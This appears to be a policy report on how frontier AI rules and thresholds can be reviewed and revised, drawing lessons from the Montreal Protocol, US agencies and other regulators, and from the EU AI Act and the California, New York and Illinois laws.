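Politicians can use a renewal bill that has to pass as leverage on unrelated issues. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors. The lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, had held up the renewal to force a special session on other subjects, including which public toilets transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and legislators renewed the board that August.

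A sunset clause for an AI licensing body would give the same leverage to anyone who could block a bill. It would especially help developers who opposed licensing, because they would only have to prevent a vote, which is usually easier than winning one.

Expiry dates for individual rules create a heavy review workload. In January 2021 the US health department issued a regulation under which most of its roughly 18,000 regulations would expire unless officials reviewed them in time. The department estimated that this would require about 3,440 assessments in the first five years. Bennear and Wiener doubted that it could manage this without more staff, and warned of disruption if rules people relied on suddenly disappeared. Opponents sued, and the Biden administration withdrew the regulation in 2022 before it took effect. President Trump revived the idea in April 2025, when he ordered energy and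 environmental agencies, including the NRC, to write expiry dates into many of their rules. His order exempted permitting systems authorized by statute.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, probably has the best record of scheduled reviews. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments at first agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs over about a decade, because scientists were still unsure how serious the damage was and industry had few substitutes. But they also agreed to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that.

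Three panels prepare each assessment. One covers the science of the ozone layer, another the effects of ozone loss on people and nature, and the third the technology and cost of alternatives. Their members include academics, officials and, on the technology panel, engineers from the industries concerned. The governments decide how to respond to the evidence the panels report.

Governments can then use a procedure called an adjustment to tighten the timetable for any chemical the treaty already covers. They try to agree by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can approve the change, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every member six months after formal notice, and no national parliament has to ratify it. Governments have always reached consensus, perhaps partly because each knows a vote is possible.

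| Agreed | Limit on the main CFCs in industrial countries | In force |
|---|---|---|
| September 1987 | Half the 1986 level by 1998–99 | January 1989 |
| June 1990 | Zero by 2000 | March 1991 |
| November 1992 | Zero by 1996 | September 1993 |

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which applies only to countries that ratify it. Governments adopted amendments alongside the adjustments at the 1990 and 1992 meetings. The 1990 adjustments took effect after about eight months and the 1990 amendment after about 25. The 1992 adjustments took about ten months and the 1992 amendment about 19. The treaty allowed the faster procedure for changes its drafters could foresee and required ratification for changes in what it covered.

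The schedule was only part of the reason for this success. By 1988 scientists had strong evidence that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the largest manufacturer, DuPont, had promised to stop making them. Governments would surely have wanted to act even without a scheduled review. The review gave them a meeting at which to do so, with the evidence already assembled and a way to make their decision binding.

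They could also check the results independently, because anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. A later study traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Regulators under an AI treaty would have no shared atmosphere to sample, so they would depend much more on inspections and on what developers told them.

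### What happens when nobody acts

Reviews are so often late that what happens to a rule in the meantime matters as much as the timetable. Most laws leave the old rule in force. Under the Endangered Species Act, for example, officials must reconsider each listed species every five years, but a species keeps its protection if they are late. Air-quality limits also stay in force when their review is late, as do British regulations that a department has failed to review.

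This default is safe when the old rule is roughly right, and it spares people sudden changes. It also benefits whoever prefers the old rule. With a pollution limit, that may be the affected companies or the environmental groups that fear a weaker limit, depending on who is in office. If a computation threshold no longer covers dangerous models, the default would benefit the developers of those models.

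When a law lapses, the government may find another way to keep the restriction. The Export Administration Act, the main American law behind the computer export limits, expired in 1994 and again in 2001. Both times, presidents kept the controls going by declaring a national emergency and using powers that Congress had not designed for them. Congress didn't pass a permanent replacement until 2018.

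Congress has occasionally written laws that automatically tighten the rules if an agency does nothing. In 1984, doubting that the EPA would ever regulate the dumping of hazardous waste, it passed a law that banned companies, in stages, from putting untreated hazardous waste in landfills unless the EPA had set treatment standards for it. The deadline for the last stage was 8 May 1990. The head of the EPA signed the final large batch of standards that day, although the agency postponed some requirements because there was too little treatment capacity.

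| If nobody acts | Examples | Who can gain by stalling |
|---|---|---|
| The old rule continues | Air-quality limits, species listings, British regulations | Anyone who prefers the old rule |
| The rule or body lapses | Texas agencies, the 2021 health department regulation | Opponents of the rule or body |
| The rule tightens | The 1984 hazardous-waste law | Supporters of stricter limits |

Making rules stricter by default when a review is missed has a particular advantage for frontier AI, because it would give developers a reason to press the regulator to finish the review and to give it the evidence it needs. Companies already press for many of the changes to American rules, and they have the money and technical knowledge to do it. For example, a computation threshold could fall by two-thirds each year unless officials had completed a review. That would roughly match the estimated gains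 in algorithmic efficiency, so the threshold would keep covering models of about the same capability even if the regulator did nothing.

If the regulator was late with a review because it was short of staff, tightening the rules by default would burden developers of harmless models. A licence requirement would hurt them far more than a duty to notify, so tightening by default suits the notification threshold better than the licensing threshold. Developers would also lobby the legislature to postpone the change, and if legislators did so routinely, people would soon stop worrying about it.

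### When scheduled reviews have worked

The most successful reviews had a date set by someone other than the agency, and someone outside who could object when it slipped. They also had people who followed the evidence between reviews. These would not have been enough without the power to act on the findings. The car-safety agency's reports changed little because nothing obliged it to reconsider a rule after reading them. The ozone panels, by contrast, reported to governments that were about to meet and could bind everyone within months.

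Frontier AI already has something like the panels. The *International AI Safety Report*, which a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in January 2025, assesses the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. But no government has to reconsider any rule when a new edition appears. McCray and colleagues would probably call this learning without changing. A law could fix that fairly easily by requiring the licensing body to respond to each edition within a set number of weeks, either proposing a change or giving reasons for leaving its rules alone.

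Keeping the scientists separate from the decision seems to help, though there is less evidence for this. All five programmes that McCray and colleagues selected had some separation, but the survey could not show that it caused their success. The soot dispute suggests that separation offers limited protection if a new head of the agency can replace the whole committee at once. Staggered terms, or letting an outside body such as the National Academies choose the members, would make that harder. An AI committee would also face conflicts of interest, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them or own shares in those companies. The ozone technology panel accepted engineers from industry and relied on other members to check them.

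The timetable is the hardest feature to copy. Reviews every four or five years suited ozone and soot because the chemistry and biology stayed the same while scientists studied them. CFCs remain in the air for decades, so an assessment that took a year to write was still accurate when governments read it. If AI capabilities doubled every four months, they would double 12 times in four years, growing about 4,000-fold. To keep its rules from falling behind by more than fourfold growth, a regime would need a review about every seven months, even with a lag of only one month.

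No air-quality or ozone review has come close to that speed while re-examining all the science. The six-monthly reviews of the American export limits were fast enough but much narrower. An AI licensing body would probably need both kinds of review. It could check its numbers against a fixed set of measurements several times a year, and hold a fuller review every year or so to ask whether it was still measuring the right thing.

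## What can change a rule between scheduled reviews?

A regulator that checks its numbers every quarter could still miss a danger that appears the week after a check. To deal with this gap, legislators can let an event or a formula change the rule, give someone the power to change it at any time, or write the rule with so little detail that it rarely needs changing.

### Triggers

A trigger starts a review or changes a duty when a specified event occurs, whatever the date. American stock exchanges have used one since 1988 to halt trading when prices fall too far in a day. They first set it at a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, which was then about 12 percent. The index kept rising, and by October 1997 the exchanges had raised the trigger only to 350 points, which was by then less than 5 percent. A fall that month set off the trigger, and the exchanges soon switched from points to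 percentages, with the first halt at 10 percent. In May 2010 the Dow fell by more than 9 percent, much of it within minutes, without setting off the new trigger. Since 2013 the first halt has come at 7 percent, measured on a broader index.

One of the exchanges' triggers was too sensitive and another did not go off during a crash, even though everyone could see the prices. Dangerous abilities in an AI model are much harder to measure than prices.

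In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany nevertheless wants legislators to write many triggers into AI law now. If AI caused heavy job losses, for example, a law already passed would raise unemployment benefits. If models reached a set score on some benchmark, another would ban developers from training them on research about human psychological weaknesses. Developers would know in advance which rules to expect, and legislators would not have to guess which future to prepare for. But Skladany says little about how to choose the benchmark, which is the hardest part. If a trigger were set at a task length of 20 hours, it might never be clear whether a model had reached it, because METR's estimates are unreliable above 16 hours.

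Test results are also noisy. Suppose a regulator uses 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. A harmless model then has a 64 percent chance of setting off at least one of them (1 − 0.95^20). If the regulator acts only when a repeat of the same test is also positive, the chance of acting on a false alarm falls to about 5 percent. But if each run catches 80 percent of real dangers, requiring two positive results lowers that to 64 percent.

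Triggers based on incidents avoid some of this trouble because an incident, such as an attack on a hospital's computers, is itself evidence. But they take effect after the harm and depend on someone reporting it.

*Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management* (Craig and Ruhl, 2014) contains a model statute under which an agency could legally use triggers. The agency would first publish a plan through notice and comment, listing what it would monitor and which readings, called "abort indicators", would mean that the plan was failing. If they occurred, the agency could end the plan by publishing a notice and waiting 30 days, and members of the public could ask a court to order it to. In court, whoever wanted to end the plan would need clear and convincing evidence.

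That standard protects the agency from constant lawsuits, but early evidence of a new AI danger may not meet it. Ending a plan also leaves a gap, since the agency must go through notice and comment again to adopt the next one. An AI law with triggers should therefore specify what applies in the meantime, such as a temporary bar on new releases.

### Thresholds that move by formula

Companies planning a large merger in the United States have to notify the government first. Congress set the main threshold for notification at $50 million in 2000 and tied it to growth in national output. By 2025 it had reached $126.4 million without another vote. The formula works because official statisticians measure national output and merging companies have little influence over it.

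An AI law could set its threshold at one-tenth of the computation used in the largest known training run. The threshold would then track the frontier without anyone having to forecast progress. But if training computation grows fourfold a year, today's largest model will drop below the threshold in about 20 months, even if it is no safer. A developer that announced an enormous training run would also raise the threshold for its competitors.

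Legislators may override a formula once it starts to hurt people. A 1997 law required cuts to Medicare's payments to doctors whenever spending grew faster than a target. Congress let one cut take effect, in 2002, then overrode the formula 17 times before abolishing it in 2015. If a computation threshold fell by two-thirds every year, Congress could override or abolish it as soon as it reached companies with allies there.

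### Power to change a list or a number

Formulas can't cover new kinds of things, so legislators often let officials amend a list. Since 1984 American officials have been able to ban a new drug temporarily, after 30 days' notice, when it poses an imminent hazard. Chemists often respond by altering the molecule slightly so it is no longer on the list. In February 2018, less than six weeks after giving notice, the Drug Enforcement Administration banned a whole family of fentanyl-like drugs at once. Some scientists objected that this would make it harder to study members of the family that might be harmless or useful. The ban was supposed to last two years, but Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in July 2025.

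AI regulators would face a similar choice. They could name particular techniques, which developers can work around, or a broad family of techniques, which would include harmless ones. A temporary power makes the broad option less risky if someone actually reconsiders it before it becomes permanent.

The European Commission can also amend many lists. In March 2015 it added four plasticisers to the substances restricted in electronics, but most manufacturers had until July 2019 to comply. Companies that make physical products can need much longer to adjust than officials need to change the list. AI developers can usually change their software faster than manufacturers can change physical products.

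### What American and European law allow

In the United States, an agency can update a rule only within the powers Congress has given it. The Supreme Court upheld temporary drug bans in 1991 because Congress had limited when officials could use them.

The Supreme Court made some other updates harder in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For 40 years, judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if the agency had changed its mind. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. They may still give weight to the agency's view, especially if the agency has held it consistently since Congress passed the law, so an agency that revises its reading starts at a disadvantage.

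Suppose Congress requires a licence for "frontier models" without defining them, and the agency at first includes only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Later it decides that smaller models with powerful tools are frontier models too. A developer could argue that the statute never covered them, and the agency's earlier reading would support that argument.

The court left Congress a way around this. When a statute expressly authorizes an agency to define a term, or tells it to do what is "appropriate", judges check that the agency has stayed within the limits of that power and reasoned properly. If a statute told the agency to define "frontier model" by regulation and to revise the definition as evidence changed, later updates would be much easier to defend.

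The agency would normally have to use notice and comment to change a rule. It can change non-binding guidance without asking for comments, but developers can ignore guidance. Craig and Ruhl would keep the full procedure for each plan and give opponents 30 days to sue. After that, the agency could adjust its measures for up to five years with almost no court review. In return, it would publish its monitoring data at least every six months and report on its adjustments every year.

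This would suit the pass marks and methods of AI tests, but Craig and Ruhl acknowledge that their approach is wrong for most agency decisions. A developer refused a licence under an adjusted rule would want a judge to hear its case, and legislators would probably have to allow that.

Under the EU's founding treaties, legislators can let the Commission amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and they must define the aims, content, scope and duration of that power. The European Parliament or the member governments can block a change or revoke the power.

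Judges ultimately decide what is essential. In 2012 the EU's highest court struck down rules on intercepting ships at sea, which governments had adopted without the full legislative procedure. It held that giving border guards such powers involved political choices and could seriously affect people's basic rights. By this reasoning, the Commission could probably change a computation threshold if the law allowed it to, but it could not turn a duty to notify into a duty to get a licence.

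### Standards that others update

Engineers can revise a technical standard without waiting for legislators or judges. In October 2014, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in an old method of encrypting web traffic. Six months later, the council that sets security standards for card payments issued a new edition that no longer accepted the method as secure. The council gave companies until mid-2016 to stop using the method, and later extended the deadline by two years.

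American law limits how far a regulator can benefit from this speed. When a federal regulation incorporates a standard, it covers only the edition it names. In 1971 OSHA adopted a 1969 design standard for forklift trucks, and it did not propose to add the current editions until February 2022. But OSHA has long avoided penalising employers who follow a newer standard that protects workers at least as well. An AI regulator could allow this in its rules from the start.

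Automatically accepting every future edition of a standard would be legally risky, because a private committee would be making binding law. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a statute that let a private body write safety rules for horse racing with only limited government review. Congress responded by giving the Federal Trade Commission the power to change the body's rules. An AI agency would need a similar power over any standard it relied on. It would also have a practical reason to want that power, because employees of the AI companies would probably hold many of the committee's seats.

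### Licence conditions and resident staff

After Fukushima, the NRC changed licence holders' duties by direct order years before it updated its general rule. It had done the same after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In February 2002, it ordered every American nuclear plant to strengthen its security. The orders took effect at once, although plants could ask for a hearing. The NRC did not finish the corresponding general rule until March 2009.

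The NRC kept the details of those orders secret, for good reason, so outsiders could not judge whether they were adequate. AI security conditions would have the same drawback. Individual conditions can also accumulate until each developer has a private set of rules that nobody compares with the others.

A regulator needs recent information to know when a condition needs changing. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American bank groups. They read frequent reports, some daily, and met managers regularly. This is continuous supervision, and Schuett and colleagues suggest that some AI regulators might even have permanent places in developers' offices.

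Continuous supervision would fit frontier AI well, because there are few companies to supervise and some of the danger arises before release. A supervisor could learn within days that a developer had changed its training method, instead of at the next annual review.

However, supervisors don't always understand what they see or do enough about it. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid. The corrosion had gone on for years while NRC inspectors were on site. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors spotted many of the problems but did too little about them. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks.

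Supervisors may also come to see things as the company does, or hope to work there one day. The NRC limits this by moving its resident inspectors after at most seven years. Regulators can also make staff wait before joining a company they have supervised, but that would make recruitment harder for an AI agency, which already has to compete with the salaries developers pay.

### Principles and safety cases

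A regulator with good information and broad powers needs fewer detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues examined how specific the requirements for nine safety practices could be. They would already specify what kinds of information developers must report about their models. They would also set fairly specific requirements for labelling AI-generated content, because regulators could adapt existing standards.

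To prevent misuse, they would set only the goal, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). Developers had mostly used human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests, but newer research suggested that changing how models represent harmful behaviour internally might work better. A rule that required the older method would have given developers little reason to look for the newer one. Schuett and colleagues would keep voluntary standards general for the same reason.

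A developer still has to show that it has met a general goal, and can do so with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts and sketches an example. The table shows a simplified version of that example.

| Part | What the developer sets out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, its users and the conditions under which the case holds | A model open to anyone with a free account, allowing for a year of better prompting and tools |
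| Objective | What counts as safe enough | A chance below 1 in 10 million a year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people |
| Argument | Why the evidence shows that the model meets the objective | The model lacks the abilities it would need to cause serious harm |
| Evidence | The results that support the argument | Capability tests, reports from outside testers and forecasts of later improvements |

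In this example, the developer must write a new case once the model improves more than the scope allows. Buhl and colleagues also suggest updating a case at regular intervals or after important events, such as the discovery of a new jailbreak.

A developer's legal duty to make a safety case can stay the same even when the argument it must make changes completely. In early safety cases, developers will mostly argue that a model is not capable enough to do serious harm. When that stops being true, they will have to show that their safeguards work or that the model can be trusted with its abilities. A regulator whose rules consisted of capability tests would then have to rewrite them. But Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has well-established methods for supporting these later arguments. They think a developer that can't make a convincing case should not release the model.

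Safety cases have drawbacks that specific rules avoid. They may be long, technical and partly secret, and two reviewers may reach different conclusions about the same one. Buhl and colleagues still prefer them for frontier AI because the technology changes quickly and only a few well-funded companies would have to write them. They would add specific rules for risks that experts understand well. As frontier models became more capable, regulators could also turn the best practices from earlier safety cases into rules for models at the older level of capability.

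### Can a regulator judge the argument?

A regulator without much expertise may be unable to tell a sound safety case from a persuasive one. In September 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. An official review in 2009 found that the contractor had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open", and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft had accepted the work anyway.

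Buhl and colleagues cite that review and conclude that safety cases need a capable reviewer to work properly. They suggest that regulators pay more than usual to attract experts, bring in outside specialists, and ask a third party to write a "risk case" against the developer's argument. A new review body could also start by giving advice and gain the power to block releases once it had some practice.

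Schuett and colleagues' more basic reply is that judging a company's safety practices is much easier than specifying them. An agency that can't follow a developer's argument is unlikely to write good detailed rules for that developer.

This is a good argument against having the agency write hundreds of pages of technical requirements. It is less convincing against simple limits, such as a cap on training computation, because inspectors can enforce a cap without understanding how the model works. Outsiders can also read and criticise a bad rule, whereas they may never see a safety case that officials wrongly accepted.

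The burden of proof helps, because a reviewer who doesn't understand a safety case should in principle reject it. But officials will find it hard to refuse a popular product just because they don't understand its safety case. There is also little evidence from other industries on whether safety cases reduce accidents, though Buhl and colleagues report that most people who work with safety cases think they are effective.

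### Private regulators under public licence

Governments could also look for the expertise outside the civil service. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments require AI companies to buy regulation from private organisations, which the government would itself regulate. These organisations would set requirements for their clients and check compliance, and the government could authorise them to collect fines.

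A private regulator could change its methods without notice and comment, and clients could leave one that was slow or wasteful, though they might also leave one that was strict. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier paper on the same model, proposes to prevent this by requiring each private regulator to show that it achieves results set by the government. A regulator that fell short would lose its licence, so regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how much harm they allowed.

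This works only if the government can measure the results. It could probably count frauds or minor break-ins, but catastrophes are so rare that a careless regulator could have the same perfect record as a careful one for years.

Ball's version instead relies on private regulators to audit their clients once a year, and on a government commission that could revoke a regulator's licence for negligence, such as ignoring violations. Every developer that the regulator had certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits, even if it had done nothing wrong, so developers would have a reason to avoid regulators known for leniency. Ball also suggests limiting the share of a regulator's staff who come from the industry, and requiring staff to sell their holdings in AI companies.

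The commission might find this penalty too severe to use. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a criminal conviction, which left large American companies with only four big auditors. Three years later, prosecutors settled with one of the four, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, and many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of losing another firm. Frontier AI might have only two or three private regulators, and revoking one licence could expose half the industry to lawsuits. The commission would probably use smaller penalties more often, such as fining the regulator or banning it from taking new clients.

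Private regulation is no longer only a proposal, since California passed a law on private verification in 2026.

### One cyber test in four places

Suppose a law requires developers to find out before release whether a model can break into computer networks. The table splits this requirement into four levels and lists a quicker and a slower documented change for each. Most of the cases come from other industries. The slower standard is a set of digital identity guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which took 31 months to go from the first draft to the final version, published in 2025.

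| Level | Its part of the cyber test | Quicker change | Slower change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Developers must test for dangerous hacking ability before release | 18 months (US confirmatory drug trials) | 10 years (EU gene-edited plants) |
| Regulation | A model that succeeds in more than 5 percent of attempts needs special approval | 6 months from proposal (NRC rule on test data) | Over 7 years (average OSHA standard) |
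| Technical standard | The simulated networks, the permitted tools and the number of attempts | 6 months (card-payment encryption) | 31 months from first draft (NIST guidelines) |
| Licence condition | One developer must repeat the test when it gives its model a new tool | 5½ months (nuclear security orders) | 12 months (orders after Fukushima) |

The cases are too few to average, and they start from different points. The quicker ones followed an attack, a security flaw, a scandal or an order from the president, so a routine change would probably take longer. For an American AI regulator, a fair guess is a few months to change a licence condition, about a year for a standard and two years or more for a regulation. There is no useful estimate for a statute, because Congress may never act.

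Suppose researchers discover in January that several copies of a model, working together, can break into networks that a single copy cannot. The test uses only one copy, so some dangerous models are passing it.

If the test method is in a standard, the committee could issue a new edition by July by moving as fast as the card-payment council did. If the regulation names the old edition, developers can keep using the old test until the agency amends the regulation, perhaps two years later. If Congress wrote "a test of a single model" into the statute, the agency can't require anything else under that provision.

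In the meantime, the regulator could amend the handful of existing licences to require each developer to test groups of copies. If this took as long as the nuclear security orders did, it would be finished in the middle of June. AI capabilities may double in four months, which is less time than the amendments would take. The regulator would therefore also need the power to order a new test or halt a release within days, about as fast as the FAA acted after the first 737 MAX crash. A licence could deal with more predictable changes in advance, much as the FDA's change plans do for medical devices.

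The new conditions should expire after about a year. By then the committee should have updated the standard for everyone, including companies that don't yet have a licence. If it hasn't, the regulator would have to renew the conditions publicly and explain why they were still necessary.

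## What powers of revision do AI laws and proposals contain?

An AI regulator can change a test, a threshold or a licence condition only if a law lets it, and the frontier AI laws passed so far give regulators little power to do so. The European Union lets its executive, the European Commission, change the main computation threshold but sets no date for reviewing it. California, New York and Illinois require yearly reports on whether their laws need updating, but only their legislatures can change the thresholds.

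### The European Union's threshold

Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* (2024) requires the European Commission to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could probably introduce a second measure, such as the computation a model uses when it answers, without new legislation.

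The Commission makes these changes through delegated acts, after consulting experts from the member states. After it adopts a change, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If the Commission needs six months to prepare a new number, the whole process takes nine to 12 months. AI capabilities that double every four months would grow about five- to eightfold in that time. The process is still quicker than most American rulemaking on contested technical questions.

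Article 112 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to review two lists every year, one of high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and one of banned practices. This yearly review does not cover the computation threshold. The Commission can add high-risk uses by delegated act within broad areas that the Act names, but adding a ban or a new area requires new legislation.

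Article 97 gave the Commission the power to change the threshold for five years from August 2024. The Commission must report on its delegated powers at least nine months before that period ends, so by about the start of November 2028. By then, almost five years after negotiators chose the threshold, the largest training runs will have grown about 900-fold if they grow fourfold a year. The power continues for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time.

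An outdated threshold does less harm in Europe than these dates suggest, because crossing it creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, but someone has to notice the danger first. After six months, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation. The Commission can therefore correct individual mistakes without changing the general rule, much as other regulators do through licence conditions.

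Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025 with advice from companies and campaign groups, and finished more than two months after the legal deadline. Developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act. They promise to reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year and to send the Commission's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months.

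The code can change without a vote in Parliament, which makes it the easiest part of the European system to update. But the Act tells the AI Office to encourage revisions only "as appropriate". A developer that declines to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, doesn't have to follow the revisions, though it must still show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties.

### How fast the EU amended its own law

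The EU has already amended the AI Act once, through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) starts from that text. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

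The whole Omnibus process took 250 days. The Commission proposed the original Act in April 2021, according to *EU AI Act*, an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. The Act entered into force more than three years later, in August 2024. The EU's reform of its rules on gene-edited plants also took three years from proposal to entry into force. Even at the Omnibus's speed, AI capabilities that double every four months would grow about fourfold before an amendment took effect.

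The Omnibus moved quickly partly because of a deadline. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force six days before that and postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Without it, companies would have faced duties that many weren't ready for. Wagner and colleagues found that revisions giving companies more time are also the easiest for American agencies to make.

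But legislators used the same bill to ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, with effect from December 2026. So the EU can add a prohibition in about eight months when a suitable bill is already going through the legislature and almost nobody will defend what it prohibits. A proposal to lower the threshold for frontier models would face determined opponents and probably take longer.

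The Omnibus also gave the Commission new delegated powers. Some products that contain AI, such as machinery, already have to meet other EU safety laws. Where those laws give equivalent protection, the Commission can limit the corresponding duties under the AI Act. It must adopt delegated acts on this by 2 August 2027, whereas legislators set no deadline for using the power to update the frontier threshold.

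### California's weaker and weaker review clause

The three American state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of their duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The states count operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold, which avoids one of the problems of counting only the main training run.

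California considered much stronger revision powers than it adopted. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a state agency to update the bill's computation thresholds by regulation every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An early version of its successor, SB 53, would have let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The bill's sponsors removed that power to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

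The version that became law, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires only advice. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department has to consider:

- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards
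- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and governments
- whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them
- whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify who meets it

These are sensible criteria, though the last two favour training computation over tests of what a model can do. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. It then sends its report to the legislature, which doesn't have to respond. The law sets no penalty for a late report. The department's usual work includes overseeing the state's own computer projects, so it may have to look elsewhere for people who understand frontier models.

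In California, a bill that follows a January report would normally pass by September and take effect the next January. Even if legislators acted on every report, the evidence behind a definition could be two years old by the time a new definition took effect.

The developers' own safety frameworks can change faster. A large developer has to review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. This is a management-based rule, so it should stay useful as the technology changes. But a developer that doesn't meet the definition of a large developer has no duty to write a framework. The legislature acknowledged that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and said it might then need to pass more legislation.

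### New York and Illinois

Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act from January 2027. The office can make rules to implement the act "as needed" and consider adding to what developers have to report or publish. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts this with California, which gave its agency no such general power to make rules.

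The office probably can't change the 10^26 threshold, because the number is in the statute. New York's highest court has strictly enforced limits on agencies' authority. In 1987 it struck down a state health council's smoking restrictions because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature.

But the office should learn a good deal between its annual reports. Developers must tell it about serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also pay the office's costs and send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. From January 2028, the office must report to the governor and legislative leaders every year and include any changes to the law it recommends.

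Illinois has stronger outside checks but weaker provisions for revision. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. The auditors judge whether a developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements, including the developer's own framework, and they can recommend improvements. The state's emergency management agency, not the auditors, is responsible for judging whether the act still covers the right models, and its first yearly report is due in January 2029. If AI capabilities double every four months, they will by then have doubled seven times since the governor signed the act. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026), would have required another department to review the definitions, but it went to the House Rules Committee in February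 and did not advance.

Both states legislated much faster than those review dates might suggest. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed with her to rewrite it. They introduced the rewrite on 6 January, and she signed it 80 days later, on 27 March (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In Illinois, an amendment filed on 11 May 2026 replaced the whole text of an existing bill, and both chambers had passed the new version by 29 May (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The House vote was 110 to 0. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

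A state legislature can replace an entire AI law in two or three months, faster than most agencies can change a rule. But New York and Illinois were largely copying California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the shared text a "de facto national compliance standard". The first state to change the threshold would have no text to copy and would face complaints from developers that now enjoy nearly uniform rules. Illinois also gave developers until January 2028 to publish their frameworks, so protection did not come as quickly as the vote.

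The shared threshold of 10^26 operations may soon need revision. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed it now, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold that covers 200 models no longer identifies only the most advanced ones. The revenue test will exempt smaller companies from the heavier duties, including any that build something dangerous.

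Legislators have also considered regulating the people who check AI models. The 2025 draft of California's SB 813 allowed the attorney general to authorise private bodies to certify AI models, and to withdraw the authorisation if technology had made a body's methods obsolete. Few AI bills have named obsolescence as a reason to act. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, concerned a state register of AI auditors. A new Virginia law requires officials to study a system of independent verifiers, according to DLA Piper (2026).

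### The enacted clauses side by side

| Law | What it fixes | Who can change it | Required review | Force of the review | If nobody holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | 10^25 operations | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No date | The Commission can act on its findings | Threshold stays |
| EU high-risk uses | A list within named areas | The Commission, in the same way | Yearly | The Commission can act on its findings | List stays |
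| EU code of practice | Measures for developers that sign | The AI Office and outside drafters | No date in the Act | Affects only developers that sign | Code stays |
| California | 10^26 operations, $500 million in revenue | The legislature | Yearly from January 2027 | Advice | Definitions stay |
| New York | The same numbers | The legislature, though the new office can add reporting duties | Yearly from January 2028 | Advice | Definitions stay |
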